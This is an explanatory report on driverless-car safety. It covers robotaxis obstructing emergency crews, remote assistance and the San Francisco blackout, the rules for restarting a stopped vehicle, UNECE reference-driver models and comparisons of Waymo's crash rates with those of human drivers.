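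The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has more data and has reached a firmer conclusion. In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous several months. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month and said it would keep using its enforcement powers, but it set no deadline for a fix and no specific penalty. The letter gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

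Moving a driverless car out of the way takes emergency crews longer than waving a human driver on. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with its police, fire and emergency departments, describes what firefighters do:

1. They walk up to the car and try to direct it with hand signals.
2. If it doesn't respond, they try to reach the company through the speaker and microphone on the outside of the car.
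3. The company's staff try to reposition the car remotely.
4. If that fails, the company may release control, and a firefighter moves the car.

Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

The third step can involve remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the ADS information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. The person might confirm that a junction is clear, or use a mouse and keyboard to place points on a map for the car to follow. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, usually with a wheel and pedals, and the vehicle may not have an ADS. Waymo's "fleet response" staff provide remote assistance. They answer questions from the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

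Brettin and colleagues describe a typical case in which an automated car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator. The operator guides the car through, then hands control back to the ADS at the far end and closes the connection.

Delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only advise it. A quarter of a second makes no practical difference to a car that is standing still while it waits for advice. A remote driver, however, sees an out-of-date picture, and each command takes time to reach the car. If these two delays add up to a quarter of a second, the car travels an extra 2.1 metres at 30 km/h before it begins to brake, or 5.6 metres at 80 km/h, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Remote drivers can compensate for a weak connection by slowing down, and some researchers have proposed planning routes only where the network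 is good enough.

A lost connection is a bigger problem. Suppose a remotely driven car takes half a second to detect this and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 73 metres from 80 km/h. One proposal, the free corridor, requires the remote driver to keep that much road clear ahead at all times. This protects whatever is in front of the car, but not the driver behind, who may have no reason to expect it to brake.

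### Should remote operation need a guaranteed stop?

Brettin and colleagues argue that companies should operate a vehicle remotely only where it can still perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre without the connection. Their example is a connection that fails while someone is remotely driving a car through roadworks. If the roadworks are within the operational design domain of the automated driving system (ADS), the ADS can take over, but then it is unclear why it needed help. If they are outside that domain, the only backup is an ADS that wasn't designed to work there. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end crash.

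Better networks would not remove the problem, because the company running the car doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues therefore want a dedicated on-board system used only to bring the car to a minimal-risk condition. Remote operation would be limited to the places and weather in which that system works. In their example, the ADS can handle a motorway at 80 km/h in dry weather, and the stopping system also works in rain, but neither works in snow. A remote operator could take over when it starts to rain. An authority might permit the car on that road in summer and forbid it in winter.

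The rule would apply to both remote assistance and remote driving. It would make the safety case easier, since a company would no longer have to prove that the connection is almost perfectly reliable. According to Brettin and colleagues, BSI's guidance on remotely operated vehicles already calls for enough self-driving ability on board to stop safely when the link fails. It also warns that braking to a halt without steering would often be risky.

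The main objection is that the rule removes much of the appeal of remote operation. Companies want human help precisely where the automation doesn't work, and a system that can stop safely among cones, workers and missing lane markings must already understand a good deal of that scene. Brettin and colleagues accept this, saying that such a vehicle would in effect be at Level 4 and that their approach rules out using remote operators to extend the ODD without limit. They reply that stopping is a narrower task than driving through, so engineers may manage it sooner. They also allow exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

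Nobody has yet tested a vehicle built to their proposal. One of the four co-authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven vehicles, though the proposed rule would restrict such companies more than it would help them. The proposal also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS rather than of a dedicated system. Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving requires a function that can perform the manoeuvre but leaves its design open.

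On balance the argument is sound for a moving car, because a company that cannot say what its vehicle will do when the link drops has no fallback. But it applies to only one car at a time. If a network fails across a city, every car that depends on it could stop correctly and the streets would still be full of stationary cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised this possibility for earthquakes, floods and fires, after a milder version happened in San Francisco.

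### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer.

Most of the detail comes from Waymo's (2026) answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, and from SFMTA's reply, which draws on the city's emergency records.

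| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble, by the company's account |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders; Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
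| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car; staff call the hotline at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units; a dispatcher is still on hold at 5.53 |
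| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the company logged as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

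The figure of 1,593 is hard to interpret. Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. It also leaves out every wait shorter than two minutes. According to Insurance Journal, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every recorded stop had happened at a different one of these crossings, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no wait of two minutes or more.

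The stops that did go wrong happened when the city had little capacity to deal with them. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Dispatchers also rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one of the delayed vehicles was 41 minutes late. These counts are probably low, because city staff were busy with the emergency and did not record everything.

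Waymo's account and the city's records conflict in places. Waymo says it knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city recorded at least four. Waymo also says the trouble at dark traffic signals began at about 5 pm, but firefighters had moved one of its cars more than two and a half hours earlier. That car may have stopped for some other reason. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars were still on the road then, and those returning to a depot had to cross dark junctions.

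### Waymo's reply

Waymo says that the cars worked as designed and that the surge in requests overwhelmed the people answering them. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and agreed that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

It also described several changes. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

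Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, largely accepts the diagnosis but draws a harsher conclusion. He told Fortune (2025) that the blackout did not appear to be a software failure in the cars but an "operational management failure". This view is more useful because each car's decision to wait for an answer was defensible, but the company was responsible for what would happen when hundreds of cars did so in the same hour.

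Outsiders cannot easily check how well the company had prepared. At a commission meeting in January, Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figures three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote assistants it has for each car, or when it would add more.

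### How a queue forms

The number of assistants matters because a queue can grow quickly. In an invented example, 600 cars ask for help at the same moment, 50 assistants are on duty and each answer takes one minute. The assistants deal with 50 cars a minute, so the last car waits 12 minutes. The average wait is six and a half minutes, and 550 of the 600 cars stand still for two minutes or more.

| Change to the example | Wait for the last car |
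|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 6 minutes |
| Each answer takes three minutes because the scene is confusing | 36 minutes |
| The cars resolve 80% of the questions themselves | 3 minutes |

A backlog can form even if the requests don't all arrive at once. If 50 assistants each handle one request a minute, they can keep up with 40 requests a minute, but at 60 the queue grows by ten every minute and reaches 600 after an hour. A fleet can therefore cope all afternoon and then stall after a modest rise in demand, which is consistent with Waymo's account of the hours before and after 5 pm.

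On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, so a small team of assistants is enough. In a blackout, they all need help at once for the same reason. Hiring enough assistants for a blackout would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of requests, as Waymo has done. The risk is that a car that no longer requests help will sometimes cross an intersection when an assistant would have told it to wait.

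The example leaves out cars that can't move even after an assistant answers their request. If new requests had stopped when Waymo suspended its service, 50 assistants would have cleared a queue of 600 in 12 minutes. In San Francisco the dispatchers' calls to the hotline went on for about two hours. Some cars needed a person to fetch them, and others were stuck behind those cars. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive doesn't help if the first car to get an answer is at the back of a line. The assistants need to see the whole street and release the car at the front first.

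### Who may release a vehicle from its stop

European rules limit how a vehicle may move off after a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A car that waits at a junction for an answer has not necessarily performed one.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis. A vehicle may leave its minimal-risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause of the stop has gone. The ADS, an on-board or remote human operator, or both can make this check. After a road accident, the vehicle may not resume normal operation until the same kind of check confirms that it is in a safe state. This rule might not have prevented the dragging in the Cruise collision, because pulling over can be part of a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

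The remote operator may not drive the vehicle. While the vehicle is stationary, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, or ask the ADS to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A person at the scene can also move the vehicle manually at up to 6 km/h, even from outside it, with a remote control that works within ten metres and in direct line of sight.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the conditions for release. It added separate rules for automated valet parking, under which a driver may end the stop by switching the car to manual and driving it away. A parking car that only seems to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it has confirmed its position.

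Kröger and Brettin compare the European rule with German and Swiss law and with the ISO standard.

| Rules | Who releases the vehicle | How it moves off |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The ADS, a human operator or both | The ADS drives, at up to 6 km/h if it is only moving to a better place |
| Germany | The ADS with the support of a remote "technical supervisor" | The supervisor accepts or selects a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, or suggests another if the vehicle asks for one |
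| Switzerland | A remote operator checks the proposed manoeuvre | If the ADS cannot move the vehicle, only a remote driver who is on site may do so |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always be involved | No detailed procedure |

The EU and ISO texts differ on whether a vehicle may restart on its own. Under the EU rule, a robotaxi that stopped for heavy rain could check that the rain had ended and drive off, but the ISO standard would require a person to take part. The ISO requirement guards against a faulty system that wrongly reports that it is working. But after a storm, every stopped car in the fleet would need a person to help it restart at about the same time.

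### Stay, rejoin, limp away or wait for a tow

None of these rules covers what the operator should do if the cause of the stop remains. For instance, a car that has lost its backup power supply may still drive well. Kröger and Brettin found no regulation that deals with such partial failures or explains how to remove a vehicle that cannot continue. They explored the choices using scenario trees, their term for chains of yes-or-no questions.

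The operator first needs to know why the car stopped and whether a health check shows it is fit to drive. The best choice then depends on where the car is.

| Where the car stopped | Because of a fault | Because it left its ODD or met something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | See whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Compare waiting there with rejoining traffic or limping to the next exit | Consider rejoining if the cause has gone; otherwise stay or limp to an exit |
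| Lane on an urban or rural road | Move it aside, unless the fault makes that more dangerous | Move it aside slowly, if it can do so safely outside its ODD |
| Side of an urban or rural road | Leave it there and arrange for someone to collect it | Rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Moving a stopped car can make things worse. The connection might drop partway, or the fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane and stop there. Drivers who have got used to the stationary car may be confused when it starts to move. Even a car without a fault may be safer staying on a motorway shoulder, because to leave it has to pull out from a standstill into fast traffic.

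An invented example shows how an operator might weigh this up. A faulty car is standing in a motorway lane, where the risk of a crash is 0.002 a minute, and a tow truck will take 20 minutes, so waiting there carries a risk of 0.04. The shoulder is 100 metres away, which takes one minute at the EU's limit of 6 km/h. Suppose that driving there carries a risk of 0.01 and waiting on the shoulder adds 0.002. There is also a 5% chance that the car gets stuck across two lanes, where waiting carries a risk of 0.08, and this adds 0.004. The total risk of moving is 0.016, so the car should move. If the chance of getting stuck were above about 36%, it should stay where it is.

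A real operator would have to estimate all of these figures within a minute or two. Kröger and Brettin doubt that people will do this reliably. The operator may have had nothing to do for hours and then face several cars at once, and most of the information comes from the sensors of the car that has just failed. Sometimes both staying and moving will carry more risk than society accepts. Many of the trees also end with a partly defective car briefly back in traffic, and the operator is responsible for allowing it to drive.

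Kröger and Brettin would like the ADS to run its own health check, propose most of the plan for leaving, and eventually need no outside help. While these vehicles are new, they expect operators and people who can go to the car to remain indispensable. Their analysis covers private cars, and they note that a fleet adds further problems, such as too little room on the shoulder for several stopped vehicles.

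### Rules on blocked responders in California and Texas

Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed emergency officials to clear driverless cars from an area by sending the company an electronic message that marks it out. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. State regulations adopted in 2026 also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" rather than a fine. The notice goes to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

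During the blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo lasted five minutes on average, mostly on hold, so a 30-second limit would have saved them a lot of time. The two-minute rule is weaker than it sounds because it requires the company to send an instruction within that time, but doesn't require the car to leave by then. During the fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent messages at 5.32 and 5.37 pm asking companies to avoid the area, and a Waymo car was blocking the street at 5.43. If that car was already stuck when the first message arrived, an instruction to leave would not have moved it.

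Texas relies more on its power to withdraw permission. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially and must provide a plan that tells first responders how to deal with them. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Because this is a severe penalty for a company with hundreds of cars, a regulator may hesitate to use it over one blocked ambulance.

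San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies about the plans, test them in exercises and share data on where, when and for how long their cars stop. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the blackout shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the companies' remote assistants, found that standards and qualifications "vary widely" and asked NHTSA to look into them. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for an answer would address the queue more directly than a limit on how long a company may take to answer the phone. But a regulator could set a sensible limit only if companies disclosed how many assistants they have and how long their cars now wait.

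## Comparing the machine's response with a human driver's

One way to judge a crash involving an automated car is to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided it. UNECE Regulation No. 157 makes this comparison part of approving motorway systems. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. An approved system also must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To apply that rule, an approval authority has to know which collisions a competent and careful driver could prevent.

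### Turning a human standard into a test

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Engineers use recordings of real traffic to find the range of speeds, gaps and sideways movements that a car could reasonably meet.
2. They generate many versions of a conflict from those ranges.
3. They simulate each version with a reference driver, a computer model of how a good driver would respond, and note which versions end in a crash.
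4. They put the automated driving system (ADS) through the same versions and compare the results.

The ADS must avoid any crash that the reference driver would avoid, because such a crash counts as preventable. When the reference driver would also crash, the ADS only has to make the collision less severe, although UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of these crashes as well.

Engineers can also replay a single real event to find out what another driver would have done. Suppose a van cut in front of a driver, who braked and avoided a crash. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) explains the method. The engineer deletes the braking from the recording, lets the car continue at a constant speed and hands it to the reference driver, while the van follows its original path. If the handover comes too late, the car is already slowing down, and if it comes too early, the simulation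 no longer resembles the real event.

### The two driver models in Regulation No. 157

Annex 3 of the regulation covers three motorway conflicts. In a cut-in, a car moves into the automated vehicle's lane. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes hard. UNECE offers two driver models for these conflicts and says that "guidance can be taken" from them. One has a fixed delay and the other brakes in proportion to the threat, but neither can steer to avoid a collision.

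| In a cut-in | Fixed-delay model (performance model 1) | Proportional model (performance model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What it notices | The other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car is slower and moving sideways onto a path that would meet its own |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| When it brakes | Time to collision is below 2 s | The gap is below a safe distance that depends on both speeds |
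| How hard it brakes | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

UNECE later added the proportional model, which allowed it to set a stricter standard. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* proposed the model to represent drivers who ease off early.

### A cut-in at 108 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car, travelling at 20 m/s, starts to move into its lane. The gap closes at 10 m/s. In the fixed-delay model, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, by another 5.5 metres while the brakes build up to full force, and by a further 3.9 metres before the speeds match. The total is about 21 metres. If the gap is smaller than that when the other car leaves its normal position, the cars collide, provided that the other car has moved into the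 first car's path by the time the gap closes.

The table compares the model with an invented ADS that brakes just as hard but responds in half a second.

| Gap when the other car leaves its normal position | Fixed-delay model | ADS with a 0.5 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Avoids the crash with 4 m to spare | Avoids it with 10.5 m to spare |
| 18 m | Hits the other car at a closing speed of 24 km/h | Avoids it with 3.5 m to spare |
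| 12 m | Hits it at 36 km/h | Hits it at 22 km/h |

The crashes at 18 and 12 metres are unpreventable by this model's standard. An ADS that took 1.15 seconds to respond would therefore meet the standard, even though a faster one could easily have avoided the crash at 18 metres.

The proportional model starts to brake much earlier. If *v* is its own speed and *u* the other car's, both in metres per second, it starts to brake when the gap falls below

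0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *u*²/14 + 4

and reaches 4 m/s² when the gap falls below

0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *u*²/14 + 2

These formulas closely resemble the safe gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. At speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, they give distances of 110 and 71 metres. At a gap of 90 metres, the model's required braking is about 2 m/s², and it exceeds 4 m/s² only if the gap falls below 20 metres.

The model brakes only if the other car's sideways movement would bring the two cars together before one has passed the other. At a gap of 110 metres, passing would take about 12 seconds, so if the cars are 1.7 metres apart sideways, a drift of 14 centimetres per second is enough to trigger braking. A driver can drift that fast without intending to change lanes.

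### What happened when the models met real near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. These came from 685 cut-in events in SHRP2, the American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the events and kept 51, leaving out those in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted or faced little danger. Olleja and colleagues removed another 13, mostly because of poor video. They then marked the other car's position by hand in the video, deleted the driver's braking and let each model drive instead.

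| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Proportional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical start of braking compared with the human | | 0.5 s later (median) | 0.7 s earlier (median) |
| Share of responses later than the human's | | 79% | 26% |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The fixed-delay model therefore failed to prevent one in eight of the crashes that the human drivers had prevented. None of the four events in which the model never braked ended in a crash.

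All three of the model's crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, which is dangerous because the model's delay is fixed. If two cars 1.8 metres wide are in adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, and one strays 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane towards the other, it still has about 1.3 metres to go before it is in the other's path. At 0.5 m/s this takes more than two and a half seconds, so the model brakes before the car is in its way. At 1.5 m/s it takes 0.9 seconds, and the car is already in the way before the model brakes. A human driver can see that a car is moving sideways faster and respond sooner.

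The proportional model had the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary German motorway traffic, it had also often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

The sample makes the fixed-delay model's result more worrying. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove about as safely as the average person or somewhat less so. A model of a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did. However, the sample included only events in which the driver avoided a crash, so the drivers could not have a worse record than the model. This bias is probably small, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The study covers only cut-ins, and 38 events are too few to estimate how often either model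 would fail on European motorways.

If a regulator relied on the fixed-delay model, an ADS could gain approval despite crashing where ordinary young drivers did not. The proportional model could instead make the test too strict. If a car drifts slightly towards the lane line and then swerves across two seconds later, the modelled driver has already slowed down because of the drift, and so avoids a crash that even a careful human driver might have been unable to prevent.

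### Simplified scenarios

Even a good driver model can produce wrong results if the simulated traffic is unrealistic. In UNECE's simulated cut-in, the other car crosses into the lane at a constant sideways speed and never changes its forward speed. Real drivers often slow down as they cut in. If the other car in the worked example braked at only 2 m/s² during the manoeuvre, the fixed-delay model would need a gap of 31 metres instead of 21.

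de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much such simplifications matter. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 braking events from drone recordings of German motorways. They simulated each event with the recorded movements and again with several simplified versions, at ten different following distances and with four driver models. Then they checked whether the simplified version produced the same pass or fail as the recorded one.

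The way the traffic was simplified changed the results significantly, and the effect depended on the type of conflict, the driver model and the definition of failure. Some alternatives matched the recorded traffic better than UNECE's version did. Engineers cannot replace the simplified traffic with recordings, because they need to test conflicts that nobody has recorded yet. But a manufacturer and an authority could reach different verdicts on the same car if they simplified the traffic differently.

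### Why keep a flawed reference driver?

Road testing alone would take too long to show that an ADS is safe, because an authority needs an answer before it lets the system onto the road. The test driving would also put people at risk. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a car would have to cover 6.62 billion kilometres to show, with the usual statistical confidence, that it has half as many fatal crashes as human drivers in Germany. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 437 million kilometres, a fifteenth of that distance.

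A reference driver also makes the regulator's expectations public. Researchers found the weaknesses of the fixed-delay model because UNECE had published its numbers, and UNECE can change those numbers. If an authority relied on expert opinion alone, it might judge one manufacturer more harshly than another for the same behaviour, and outsiders could not tell why.

The two models could be useful together even in their present form. If an ADS crashes where the late-braking model does not, it has clearly done badly. If only the early-braking model avoids the crash, the authority could look at the event more closely. This would not cover conflicts that people escape by steering, because neither model includes steering.

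Olleja and colleagues do not say whether regulations should contain such models, but they want any that are included to be better. They say a model should account for how quickly the other car is moving sideways, and researchers should compare the timing of its braking with that of real drivers in near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday traffic. Olleja adds that nobody has defined what taking "guidance" from the models means. A manufacturer might treat beating them as proof that its system is good enough.

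### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo's own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict"), uses the surprise-based account of human responses, so its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. The fixed-delay model always takes 1.15 seconds to respond. According to the surprise-based response-time formula, an attentive driver responds faster than this whenever the danger becomes unmistakable in less than about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the fixed-delay model's poor results in fast cut-ins. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from rear-end conflicts and measures response time from the first surprising evidence.

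The NIEON model represents a driver who is never tired, drunk or distracted and is always looking in the right place. Olleja calls this superhuman, since no driver can watch the road ahead and both sides at once. An ADS that fell short of NIEON might still be safer than the people it replaced, so a regulator who insisted on that standard could delay a system that would reduce harm. But an ADS has sensors that monitor all sides continuously, so it seems reasonable to expect more of it than of a person. The choice of benchmark depends on the purpose of the test. Comparison with an attentive driver shows what was achievable in a particular conflict, while comparison with the average driver shows whether replacing people with machines would reduce crashes overall.

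Newer work has measured how far real drivers fall short of constant attention. Olleja and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo combined more than 6,000 hours of driving data with simulated rear-end crashes. Drivers who followed only 0.7 seconds behind another car looked away for slightly shorter periods than those who kept a gap of 3.1 seconds. This reduced their crash risk by about a quarter, far too little to make up for the shorter gap. In a related study, drivers seldom began to look away once within about three to five seconds of a collision. The drivers were employees hired to collect the data, so other drivers may be less careful.

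The conflicts in a test also need to be as severe as real crashes. Olleja and colleagues created rear-end crashes from recordings by simulating a following driver who never reacted. The crashes they made from everyday motorway traffic were milder than those in a German crash database, and an automatic braking system avoided more of them. In more than half of the German crashes, the vehicle in front was not braking but was stationary or much slower. A car stopped in a traffic lane is likely to cause this kind of crash, and recordings of normal motorway traffic contain few situations that could produce one.

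### Crash rates on real roads

Robotaxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, which publishes its mileage. By its own count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark.

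*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
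| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

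### How the studies match people and machines

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are difficult to compare because the two groups report crashes differently. For most of this period, American robotaxi companies had to report almost any physical contact, while people often do not report even crashes that injure someone. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, officially estimated at 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

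Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents, excluding those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 64 of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves the true reduction compared with human drivers uncertain, between about 60% and 76%.

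The results also vary by city. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to Collision Repair Mag. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven too little there for a reliable comparison. Waymo's own comparison for San Francisco shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crashes and different years. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area. If Waymo drives mainly on busy central streets, the IIHS method compares it with people driving in easier conditions.

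Another problem is that many robotaxis are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. An empty car has nobody on board to injure, so its crashes look milder. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raises the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about two-fifths of the difference. Waymo's injury comparison has the same weakness. The IIHS count is less affected because a crash can be worth reporting even if nobody is hurt.

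Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. The exact size of the advantage is less certain, and all the per-mile figures depend on mileage that Waymo itself supplies. The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks also leave out motorways, where an in-lane stop is most dangerous.

### Hitting others and being hit

The remaining crashes are more informative about how robotaxis stop. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's own figures, 88 front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, while there were only 15 crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404.

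Jang found a similar pattern across all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Driverless cars were also much more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary when struck in other ways. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of them were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars.

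There is only weak evidence that robotaxis brake unexpectedly and catch out the drivers behind them. Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human-driven ones, and Jang found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely to be stationary than other cars. But drivers following a robotaxi do not benefit much from its quick reactions, because they still need their usual time to notice that it has slowed down.

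The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which may affect these findings. Jang used an AI model to sort the descriptions and checked its answers against the damage recorded elsewhere in the reports. The model recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, apparently because the wording suggested otherwise, so Jang used the recorded damage for the rear-end result. The descriptions could mislead human readers in the same way.

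### What crash rates leave out

According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh described crash rates as a really important way to measure safety, but one of many. They are a poor measure of whether a vehicle stops when it should. A robotaxi can block an ambulance for ten minutes or stop needlessly in a busy street without crashing. Most of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would not appear in any of these crash-rate comparisons.

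Waymo's crash rate would also leave out some crashes that a stopped car causes. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, because police databases record human-driven cars' crashes in the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes a crash in which two drivers collide while swerving around a robotaxi that has stopped in its lane.

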